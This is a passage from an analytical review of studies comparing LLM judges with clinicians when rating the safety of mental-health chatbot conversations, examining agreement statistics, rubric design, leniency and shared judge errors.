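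In the next table, the figures for individual dimensions come from the first preprint of the study, *VERA-MH*. The judge is GPT-4o, and the consensus is the rating that at least two of the three clinicians chose.

| Dimension | Alpha among clinicians | Alpha, judge and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Confirms risk | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Guides to human care | 0.63 | 0.69 |
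| Supportive conversation | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| All dimensions together | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The clinicians' overall alpha is higher than their alpha for any one dimension. This can happen because the chatbots did much worse on some dimensions than on others. The clinicians found a high potential for harm in 145 of 270 ratings for confirming risk but in only 2 of 270 for supportive conversation. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool will therefore often differ, which makes the expected disagreement large and raises alpha. The five separate alphas average 0.62, and only two reach the 0.70 threshold that Bentley and colleagues set for the overall figure. However, very lopsided ratings probably lowered alpha on some dimensions.

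When the clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 disagreements). The rubric's structure makes this split more likely. For confirming risk, a chatbot that asks a clear question about suicide can get the best rating, and one that doesn't ask gets the worst. The middle rating is for asking repeatedly or unnecessarily. Two clinicians who differ slightly about whether a question was clear enough can therefore give opposite ratings. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a different answer to one item can reverse a rating and that this may weaken the rubric's validity.

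### The VERA-MH judge

GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.81, and the other three judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82. As with MindEval, a consensus is easier to match than a single clinician, so a fairer comparison adds GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater. Alpha for that larger group was 0.76. GPT-4o's ratings differed from individual clinicians' in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, about as often as the clinicians' ratings differed from each other (229).

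Raters can disagree at similar rates and still make different mistakes. GPT-4o matched the consensus least on AI boundaries, where the clinicians agreed with each other most. The clinicians found a high potential for harm there in 14% of their ratings, mostly because a chatbot had diagnosed the user, while GPT-4o found it in only 3%.

The four judges' sensitivity ranged from 77% to 85% on the 106 cases that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha but missed 24 of these cases, the most of any judge, compared with 16 for GPT-5.2. The difference could be due to chance, but it shows why a developer shouldn't choose a safety judge by alpha alone. GPT-4o gave the rating of high potential for harm 98 times. If its sensitivity was in the same range, its specificity was about 95% to 98%.

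When GPT-4o and clinicians disagreed about whether a reply had a high potential for harm, GPT-4o underestimated the harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times. Bentley and colleagues suggest that the model tends to be cautious when it disagrees with clinicians, but they base this on its most common mismatch, which was to find a high potential for harm where a clinician saw best practice.

Each model judge was also consistent when it scored the same conversations five times, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98. The four models agreed less with each other (0.78). As a judge, GPT-4o matched the consensus best when GPT-4o was also the chatbot (0.92) and worst when the chatbot was Gemini 3 (0.71). It may have favored its own style, but the clinicians also agreed most about GPT-4o's conversations. In practice rounds, raters had been less consistent when chatbots gave longer, more complicated replies.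 Because bias remains possible, Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling scores from several judges.

### Why did the two groups differ so much?

The studies differed in almost every respect that could affect agreement.

| Feature | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH study |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations |
| Subject | Ten kinds of mistake | Suicide risk |
| Rubric | Eight five-point scales | 30 items on five dimensions |
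| Preparation | 90 minutes together | Three practice rounds with feedback |
| Choice of raters | For different backgrounds | Partly for agreement in practice |
| Same rating from two raters | 31% to 38% | 83% |
| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Average alpha per scale or dimension | 0.03 | 0.62 |

Spring Health's first attempt helps narrow down the explanations. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, asked 15 clinicians to rate a small set of simulated conversations with an earlier rubric and limited training. For each dimension, the clinicians chose from broad options such as "missed opportunity" and "actively damaging". Pairs of clinicians agreed only 43% of the time. Judging by how often they used each option, chance alone would have produced 33% to 44% agreement. Alpha was therefore probably between about 0 and 0.15, which is no better than the psychiatrists'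 overall alpha.

Before the second study, the team rewrote the rubric as specific items, trained the raters much more and selected some of them by their performance. Agreement rose to 83%. Both studies were about suicide risk, so poor agreement on that subject isn't inevitable. But the team made these changes together and also used new conversations, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

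The 15 clinicians in the early trial read whole conversations and agreed poorly, as did the four psychologists who checked MindEval's judge. This also counts against the idea that whole conversations are simply easier to rate than single replies. A single reply does force raters to guess at what they can't see, and Psychiatrist B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply.

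The high agreement could also come from the "not relevant" rating. When two clinicians both decide that a user shows no suicide risk, they automatically agree on all five dimensions, which could inflate alpha. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without these automatic ratings and, in a separate check, gave more weight to larger disagreements. The estimates ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, so neither issue explains the high agreement.

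The psychiatrists' agreement was low partly because their scores were bunched together, which lowers an ICC. Their average scores for harm were close to the top of the scale, whereas the VERA-MH clinicians used all four ratings fairly often. But bunching usually leaves percent agreement high, and the psychiatrists gave identical scores only about a third of the time across all eight scales. Bunching also can't explain why A and C were more than a point apart on average for both boundaries and empathy.

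Concrete items probably explain much of the difference. On the broad scales, the psychiatrists seem to have relied on a general impression. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries at 0.90, although these are supposed to be separate qualities. Boundaries was the psychiatrists' worst scale but the VERA-MH clinicians' best dimension, perhaps because the VERA-MH rubric classes failing to mention being an AI as suboptimal with a low potential for harm, so raters don't have to decide for themselves how serious it is. According to *VERA-MH*, the paper that describes the current benchmark, this item-by-item structure made both clinicians and judges more consistent.

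Items may not be enough to produce agreement without training, though. In Roth and colleagues' study, tutors who had little training in the new behavior-based scale agreed no better on it than on the old one. The VERA-MH raters practiced on 40 conversations and received feedback from an expert in small groups and one to one. During the study, the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback. Agreement didn't rise further (alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90), but the checks and feedback may have prevented drift.

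Jafari and colleagues argue that longer training has a drawback, because experts who discuss their ratings until they agree may be conforming to the group instead of judging independently. This objection is serious if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think. It matters less if the aim is to apply a published standard consistently, but then the standard must be justified by something other than the raters' agreement.

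The choice of raters also favored agreement in one study and disagreement in the other. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients. In the VERA-MH study, six counselors and therapists began the training, and the researchers kept the four whose ratings came closest to a psychologist's reference ratings. The panel also included two psychologists. The alpha of 0.77 therefore measures agreement among people who had already shown they could apply the rubric as its designers intended, and average clinicians using it would probably agree less.

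All six raters also worked for Spring Health, the company that created the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures, culture and risk management guidelines may have inflated agreement. Nobody can estimate this effect until outside clinicians rate the same conversations, but it could be large. Including an outside expert halved the ICC in one of the depression trials that Roth and colleagues describe. Outside raters would also need to test the current version of VERA-MH, which has up to 35 questions and 100 simulated users instead of ten.

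### Less noise, or a question settled in advance?

One interpretation is that better rubrics remove noise. Clinicians who seem to hold different values may have understood a vague scale differently, applied it inconsistently or let a general impression affect every score. The early VERA-MH trial supports this interpretation, because clinicians working on the same benchmark are unlikely to have held irreconcilable views in one study and nearly identical ones in the next. The interpretation also fits the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, where A and C could both defend their scores from the written descriptions.

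Another interpretation is that writing a rubric settles the disputed questions before anyone starts rating. Using the VERA-MH form, the two clinicians who disagreed about the sleepless woman would both have failed the chatbot for not asking her directly about suicide. Their ratings would agree perfectly because the form has no place for the second clinician's opinion that the open question was the safer choice.

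The rubric's mild rating for false alarms also reflects a judgment about the trade-off on which psychiatrists A and B disagreed. *VERA-MH* explains in its supplement that offering crisis resources to someone who isn't suicidal could make them disengage or stop paying attention to such offers, but is unlikely to cause immediate harm. A clinician who thinks losing the user is the greater danger would weigh the two errors differently.

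Some of the questions the rubric settles are factual. For example, it requires chatbots to ask directly about suicide, partly because research has found that such questions don't cause or worsen suicidal thoughts. That evidence can address a clinician's concern that asking directly might plant the idea. But evidence alone can't determine how many unnecessary warnings are acceptable to prevent one missed crisis.

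*VERA-MH* acknowledges that choosing what to measure is never neutral and that views of best practice may change. Its designers invited public comments for 60 days, including from people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts. Bentley and colleagues called the clinicians' consensus a gold standard in their preprint. They changed this to a reliable consensus reference in the published paper, which is closer to what their data support.

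Both interpretations are probably partly right, but neither study can show how much each explains. Researchers could test this by asking outside clinicians to complete the rubric items and then judge for themselves whether the chatbot had put the user at risk. Agreement on both would mean that the broad scales had mostly been adding noise. If the clinicians agreed on the items but not on the risk, the rubric would have produced consistent answers without resolving the clinical disagreement.

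## How closely do LLM judges match clinicians on safety?

By most published figures, including those from the VERA-MH study, LLM judges agree with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with each other. But they do best on concrete yes/no questions, and worse on how serious a risk is and whether a criterion applies. Some of their highest agreement scores come from questions that have the same answer for almost every conversation.

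Developers use such ratings to describe their progress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behavior. Such figures are reliable only if the people or models grading the responses are reliable.

### What a high percentage contains

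*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement. The benchmark uses conversations of up to 20 turns between chatbots and simulated users, who may be at risk from one or more of suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence, or from none of these. Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 conversations, with at least three rating each one. The researchers took the most common answer to each question as the consensus and settled ties and discrepancies themselves. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%.

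| Part of the rubric | Items compared with the judge | Clinician pairs agree | Judge agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgment | 1,270 | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Exploring the risk | 2,794 | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Five other dimensions, such as support and boundaries | 2,687 | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Identifying the risk | 762 | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Severity of the risk | 604 | 75.3% | 82.5% |

The headline figures cover only the first three rows. Adding the last two lowers them to about 92.6% for the judge and 87.8% for the clinicians.

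More than half of the items behind the 94.2% come from the first and third rows, where the judge almost never departed from the consensus. These items may have been very easy. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the average score is 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment and between 98.3 and 99.8 for each of the five other dimensions. These scores come from the same judge but from other conversations, so they are only a rough guide. If scores for the clinicians' 151 conversations were similarly high, a judge that gave every conversation full marks would have agreed with the clinicians nearly as often as GPT-4o did. Vowels and colleagues report only percent agreement, which doesn't correct for chance.

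Chatbots differ most in how they explore a risk, for example by asking about immediate danger, past episodes and sources of support. Leaderboard scores for this dimension range from 22 to 93. A developer using the benchmark to choose between chatbots therefore relies mainly on items where the judge's agreement was 87.0%.

In *SAFE-Teen*, the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.63. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. Most of the 22 criteria don't apply to any given conversation, so raters can often agree just by marking them as not applicable.

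### Does the criterion apply?

Most of the disagreement in *SAFE-Teen* was about whether a criterion applied. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, before they saw the LLM judge's answers. They decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.55.

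The example of the sleepless woman shows how such disagreements can arise, although the simulated users in this test are teenagers. One criterion covers users who express suicidal thoughts, and another covers those who show indirect signs of risk without mentioning suicide. A wish not to wake up could fall under either. Two raters who both fault the chatbot for not asking about suicide might record the fault under different criteria, and this would count as two disagreements in the comparison.

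Sonnet's alpha was 0.66 on the 58 ratings where both it and the majority of clinicians marked the criterion as applicable. The other candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.51 on 53 ratings. These figures exclude cases where the judge did not mark a criterion that the clinicians thought applied. Fifty-eight ratings is also fewer than three per criterion, which is too few to measure how well the judge handles any single one. The researchers then used Sonnet to score 32,555 conversations.

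The comparison also left out the cases that were probably hardest. These were the 46 of 658 combinations of conversation and criterion for which all three clinicians chose different categories.

Vowels and colleagues excluded a comparison whenever either side marked the item as not applicable, so their percentages for the main dimensions don't reflect disagreements about whether an item applied.

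### How serious is the risk?

In K-Bench, agreement was lowest on severity, both among clinicians and between the LLM judge and the clinicians' consensus. Each of the four risks is rated none, low, high or imminent. For suicide risk, the judge matched the consensus in 77.5% of conversations, while pairs of clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time. Vowels and colleagues found that most disagreements were between neighboring levels, especially high and imminent. Clinicians had the same difficulty judging urgency when they rated patients.

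Even these percentages include many easy cases, because every conversation gets a severity rating for all four risks, including those that are absent. The published counts imply that the consensus found a risk present in 254 of 604 ratings and absent in 350. A judge that always answered "none" would have scored 58%. If GPT-4o correctly recognized all 350 absent risks, it must have matched the level of only 148 of the 254 present ones, which also comes to 58%. (If it raised some false alarms, it did better than that on the risks that were present.)

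A rough correction for chance gives a kappa of about 0.7 between the judge and the consensus and about 0.6 between two clinicians, assuming the risks that were present were spread fairly evenly over the three levels. The judge does seem to track severity, but much less closely than one might think from the 94.2% figure.

Judges can also differ widely from one another on crises. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three LLM judges with one psychologist. On about 11 turns that called for crisis handling, the judges' ICCs with the psychologist were 0.71, 0.20 and 0.15. A Gemini judge scored the replies on these turns almost two points more leniently than the psychologist. Eleven turns are too few to rank the judges. The psychologist flagged a crisis in only 6.9% of turns, so even a large error on crises could have little effect on an overall coefficient.

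In the same comparison, the ICC between the judges' combined scores and the psychologist's was 0.69 for boundaries, 0.66 for affective complexity and 0.53 for the safety of advice, but only 0.18 for empathy and 0.06 for tone. For some of the qualities with the lowest agreement, scores were bunched near the top of the scale, so the judges may be somewhat better on them than the coefficients suggest.

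Broad scales can make a judge more lenient as well as less consistent with people. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had one judge score 57 conversations with emotional-support chatbots twice, first on a scale from 1 to 10 for each quality and then with five pass/fail questions for each. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and the score for clinical appropriateness fell from 7.7 to 4.0. The ranking of the three chatbots also changed, with a different one in first place. No clinician scored these conversations, so the test can't show which scoring method is closer to clinical opinion.

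Reese and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which LLM judges agreed very little with people about the safety of mental health replies. They suspect that the study's ten-point scale and overly broad criteria caused the disagreement. Their own study used yes/no questions that covered only psychosis.

### Is the reply harmful?

The narrower questions generally worked well, but agreement varied by judge and by question. Across 448 answers, kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. Agreement was poor on whether a reply embellished a delusion, with a kappa of 0.34 for the majority vote of the three judges. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define in terms of visible behavior.

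Some replies clearly reinforce a delusion. When a user described green shadows that were trying to steal their powers, Llama advised them to create a protective barrier. But raters could easily differ over a reply that only acknowledges how frightening the shadows must be. Raters can more easily judge whether a reply makes a referral, because they only have to check for the suggestion. But a chatbot can therefore pass this check with one stock sentence while the rest of its reply reinforces the delusion.

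The jury's overall kappa was 0.74, no better than Gemini's alone. Reese and colleagues think the jury may not have scored higher because two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. But the three judges averaged 0.66 individually, so a developer who didn't know which was best could expect a higher kappa from the jury than from picking one judge.

*MHSafeEval* tested a broader judgment, whether a counselor had been harmful at all. GPT-4o-mini scored severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score of 2 or more as harmful. They compared these results with yes/no verdicts from two experts, leaving out dialogues on which an expert was neutral. GPT-4o-mini flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful. The paper doesn't report specificity, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct the counts.

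| Reference | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 75 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Expert B | 63 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 39% |
| Harmful only if both experts said so | 59 | 3 | 16 | 8 | 33% |

Whichever standard in the table is used, the judge flagged more than half of the harmless dialogues. Few dialogues were harmless, so the true specificity could be considerably higher or lower. The benchmark's method may also have made false alarms more common in the sample. It rewrites the simulated client's messages up to five times and stops once the judge flags harm, which favors dialogues the judge wrongly flagged as well as ones where the counselor did harm.

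The researchers then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the same counselor replies. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini about whether a reply was harmful in 41% to 62% of cases, depending on which chatbot played the counselor. *MHSafeEval* presents this as a check on whether GPT-4o-mini favored chatbots from its own developer, and finds no sign that it did. But two judges that disagree this often would produce very different estimates of how much harm the chatbots caused.

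### Who are the humans?

In the psychosis study, the two human raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.80) more than any LLM judge agreed with their consensus. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that neither rater had clinical training. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped develop the criteria, so the study shows that models can apply clinicians' rules much as careful laypeople do. Clinicians might have rated the same replies differently.

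*MHSafeEval* doesn't report agreement between its two experts, but the reconstructed counts set an upper limit. Both experts judged 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of them harmful. At least one expert called each of the other 24 harmless. The experts gave only 32 harmless verdicts in total, so they can have agreed that a dialogue was harmless in at most eight cases. They therefore agreed on no more than 81% of the dialogues, with a kappa of at most about 0.41. The judge's kappas of 0.33 to 0.39 may be close to what a third expert would have achieved, so they may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the judge's limitations.

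Human agreement was weaker still in another part of Chacón Sartori's work. Two licensed psychologists read transcripts in Mexican Spanish from two undisclosed chatbots and chose which they preferred, without knowing which was which. They agreed on 8 of the 17 choices that could be compared (47%). The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one psychologist on 16 of 21 choices (76%) and with the other on 9 of 15 (60%). Chacón Sartori treats the psychologists' agreement as the reference ceiling and notes that the judge met or exceeded it, but random choices would also be expected to exceed it, because they would match each psychologist half the time.

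The judge's better result is also less impressive than it looks. Its AC1 with the first psychologist was 0.61, which implies that one chatbot received roughly 73% of their combined choices. With preferences that lopsided, kappa would be only about 0.4. The psychologists were also choosing the chatbot they preferred overall rather than judging whether either was safe.

In the early VERA-MH trial, Belli and colleagues found that the judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the dimension, while clinicians matched each other on 36% to 48%. But the judge gave the best rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. A judge can therefore agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other and still be far more lenient than they are.

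*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* introduced the auditing system SIM-VAIL and used LLM judging at a much larger scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more than 90,000 ratings of individual turns from 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users. The ratings covered 13 dimensions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Vowels and colleagues describe SIM-VAIL's automated scores as closely aligned with clinical ratings. However, the clinicians' single-rater ICC was only 0.31, which means they differed too much for any judge to align closely with each of them, and a judge could at best track their average.

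The next table lists the comparisons. Coefficients in different rows aren't directly comparable, so it is safer to compare the last two columns within a row than to rank the judges.

| Study | Human raters | Material | Humans with each other | Judge with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 6 clinicians | 90 conversations | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.81 |
| Vowels and colleagues, main dimensions | 6 clinicians | 151 conversations | 89.4% | 94.2% |
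| Vowels and colleagues, severity of suicide risk | 6 clinicians | 151 conversations | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| *SAFE-Teen*, all criteria | 10 clinicians | 30 conversations | Alpha 0.55 | 91%, alpha 0.63 |
| *SAFE-Teen*, applicable criteria | 10 clinicians | 58 ratings | – | Alpha 0.66 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | 64 replies | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75; jury 0.74 |
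| *MHSafeEval* | 2 experts | 100 dialogues | Kappa at most about 0.41 (inferred) | 78% to 87%, kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Chacón Sartori, preferences | 2 psychologists | 50 transcripts | 47%, AC1 −0.04 | 76% and 60%, AC1 0.61 and 0.20 |
| *aipsy-judge* | 1 psychologist | 173 items | – | ICC 0.06 (tone) to 0.69 (boundaries) |

In the first four rows, the judge's figure is higher than the clinicians', partly because the researchers compared the judge with a consensus or majority. Those rows are the best evidence that judges can apply a detailed safety rubric, because panels of clinicians rated whole conversations.

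### Familiar conversations

Some of the judges may have scored well partly because their developers had already worked with the test conversations. Vowels and colleagues tuned their judge's prompt on some transcripts and held out others for validation, but the 94.2% covers all 151 transcripts, and they give no separate result for the holdout set. The final judge is labeled "v42", which suggests a good deal of revision. If they revised the prompt until the judge matched the clinicians on some of those transcripts, it would probably agree with clinicians less on new ones.

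Tuning the judge doesn't guarantee a close match, though. Its prompt included special instructions for exploring the risk of domestic violence, yet agreement on that part was 81.8%, the lowest of the four risks. Outside researchers can't check how much the tuning helped, or calculate a kappa, because the team keeps the transcripts, ratings and judge prompt private. This is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their chatbots on the test.

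In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians rated 30 conversations in two rounds, of 10 and then 20, and discussed the results to refine the rubric. The researchers compared four ways of prompting a judge on eight clinician-reviewed conversations and chose to score one criterion at a time. They then chose Sonnet over GPT-6.1 Sol because it agreed better with the clinicians on the same 30 conversations, which probably inflates its reported agreement somewhat. They also updated the rubric after the two rounds, so the published agreement may not apply to the version of the rubric they used for the main evaluation.

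## Which errors can high agreement hide?

An LLM judge can score high on the usual coefficients of agreement with clinicians and still be too lenient, make the same mistake every time, share its mistakes with other judges, or favor chatbots from its own developer. Fairly simple checks can expose these errors.

### Leniency

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLM judges with three experts trained in psychiatry. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 messages from people seeking help, each with one human reply and nine from language models. The experts and judges scored all 10,000 replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The researchers averaged the scores for each source of replies and calculated how consistently the judges and experts ranked the sources.

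The table shows the range across the four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Ranking agreement is the consistency form of the ICC, which leaves out differences in overall strictness. Overrating is a judge's average score minus the experts' average.

| Quality | Ranking agreement | Overrating | Experts' averages, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
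| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

A model can rank replies much as experts do but still score them higher. GPT-4o's empathy scores had an ICC of 0.84 for consistency with the experts but only 0.29 for absolute agreement, because it scored replies 0.82 of a point higher than they did.

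Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and not yet reliable enough to automate safety ratings. The low ICCs for safety are weak evidence for the conclusion about safety, because the models differed least on safety, and small differences between models lower an ICC by themselves. The confidence intervals are also very wide (0.12 to 0.86 for GPT-4o).

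The leniency on safety is more worrying than the researchers' description of it as a low bias suggests. The experts' average safety score was about 4.7 out of 5, so no judge could have overrated safety by more than about 0.3 on average. The experts took off an average of 0.28 points per reply for safety, while o4-mini took off 0.03.

A judge can rank chatbots well and still score single replies inaccurately, because averaging over 1,000 conversations cancels much of the error. On informativeness, o4-mini had a ranking agreement of 0.92, but its scores for individual replies were typically off by about 0.9 points.

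LLM judges can be lenient about replies to suicidal people too. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues) tested three models from mid-2024 on the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory. This training tool has 24 remarks by hypothetical patients, each with two possible clinician replies. The models scored every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated with those of expert suicidologists at 0.93 but were 0.86 points higher on average. The correlation was 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.61 points higher than the experts, and 0.81 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.73 points higher. The experts rated the average reply slightly inappropriate (−0.20), while all three models rated it slightly appropriate.

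The inventory's total score also hides leniency, because it adds up the distances from the experts' ratings without showing whether each rating was too high or too low. Claude's total was 36.7, closer to the experts than the 41.0 an earlier study found for counselors who had just completed training. Judging from the published figures, about nine-tenths of Claude's distance came from rating replies too high. The models received only the inventory's instructions, so a more detailed prompt might have reduced the bias.

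Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, found the same pattern with a newer chatbot. Eleven mental health professionals compared ten replies by GPT-5.2 with what therapists had said at the same points in real sessions. The judge, o3-mini, rated the same replies. Its scores correlated with the professionals' at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the quality being rated, and both rated GPT-5.2 above the therapists. But the judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65 out of 7, while the professionals gave it 5.30.

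The difference was largest for counterproductive or inappropriate content. The judge gave all ten GPT-5.2 replies a perfect 7, while the professionals' average was 5.10. Because the judge's scores were identical, they couldn't show which chatbot replies were worse. The correlation of 0.72 on this scale must have come from differences among the therapists' replies and between their replies and the chatbot's.

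Evaluators can detect leniency by reporting the average signed error, which is the judge's score minus the clinicians', with minus signs kept. For yes/no ratings, they can count the errors in each direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, for example, GPT-5.5 approved 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician approved.

Subtracting the average error from a judge's scores works only if the judge is equally lenient toward everything it scores. Kamber and colleagues' judge overrated GPT-5.2 by 1.35 points but the therapists by only 0.95, so subtracting the same amount from both would still overstate GPT-5.2's lead. Not all judges are lenient, and the TherapyGym judge, for instance, raised many false alarms about crises. Evaluators therefore need to measure the direction of error for each judge and task.

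### Whole categories of missed harm

A judge can have a small average error and still miss almost every case of one category of harm. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental health professionals rate answers to 100 questions from a public counseling forum. Each question had answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum, and five professionals rated each answer. The professionals agreed well, with alphas of 0.72 to 0.83.

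Nine LLM judges then rated the same answers. On toxicity, which covered harmful, stigmatizing and dismissive language, all nine consistently gave the lowest score, 1, while the professionals' averages ranged from 1.36 for Llama to 2.56 for the therapists. The researchers also asked the judges to copy out any toxic or factually incorrect sentences. Most judges found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. They did somewhat better at finding medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

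In a second test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific faults, such as recommending a medication or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked which answers contained the targeted fault. Eight judges matched the professionals on 63% to 74% of answers. But judging from the published rates, only about 26% of the answers had the fault, so a judge that never reported one would also have matched the professionals on about 74%.

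Li and colleagues also report F1, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.50, which implies a sensitivity of about 57% and a specificity of about 75%. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.42. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. To find out, a developer would need to know their sensitivity for each type of harm.

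### Consistent mistakes

Scoring a reply repeatedly can't reveal an error that a judge makes every time, and averaging the scores doesn't reduce it. The VERA-MH judges, for example, were highly consistent across runs but missed some cases that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Two small judge models scored 300 answers to general questions, unrelated to counseling, three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average.

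Larger models are generally more accurate than these two, but they can be just as consistent in their mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated sets of ratings on the suicide inventory had an average correlation of 0.99, yet the model rated 39 of the 48 replies more favorably than the experts did.

Rewording the judge's instructions is a harder test of stability than repeating identical runs. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether later astronomy papers had answered a set of research questions. Kappa between identical runs was 0.91 to 0.95. It fell to 0.68 when Mao reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced label names such as "answered" but the definitions stayed the same. The ratings evidently depended partly on the label names. A safety judge's ratings might likewise depend on the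 phrase "high potential for harm" as well as the criteria under it.

A judge that passes this test could still be wrong, so evaluators also need items with a known answer. Mao created some by giving the judge papers retrieved for a different question. The judge found that later research had engaged with 74% of the questions when it had the right papers, and 20% when it had the wrong ones. The drop shows that the judge was using the evidence, but the 20% were errors, because the correct answer should have been no whenever the papers were wrong.

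Evaluators of counseling chatbots could plant errors in a similar way. They could take a reply that clinicians consider safe, remove its question about suicide or add a sentence that endorses a delusion, and check whether the judge's rating falls. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because planted errors are often more obvious than natural ones and cover only the harms the evaluator thought of.

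### Mistakes that models share

Using several judges reduces the risk that one model's quirks decide the result, but it doesn't help when the judges make the same mistake. In the astronomy study, five models and two human raters labeled the same 90 items. The human raters were Mao, who is not an expert in the field, and a professional annotation team that produced one set of labels. These two agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the same label for 67 items, with a kappa of 0.60. But the five models' kappas with the professional team were only 0.17 to 0.26.

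If Mao had checked only whether the two leading models agreed, the judge would have seemed far more reliable than the human comparison suggests. Mao concludes that the labels were too loosely defined, so the models may have interpreted them the same way rather than made the same mistakes. Models can also agree because they avoid the same label. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, but each used "answered" at most four times, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times.

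The medical study of missing information is closer to counseling. It deleted the second half of the user's last message and tested whether chatbots acknowledged that they lacked information. Four judges from four companies agreed fairly well on the replies (kappa 0.65). All four approved 31 of the 50 replies that clinicians also rated. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31, and the more lenient one 16%.

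Requiring all four judges to approve a reply worked better than letting a tie count as approval. It halved the number of approved replies that the stricter clinician had rejected, from 16 to 8. But no voting rule could separate the remaining eight from the replies that deserved approval, because the judges had voted the same way on all of them. (With only 50 replies, the comparison of voting rules is exploratory.)

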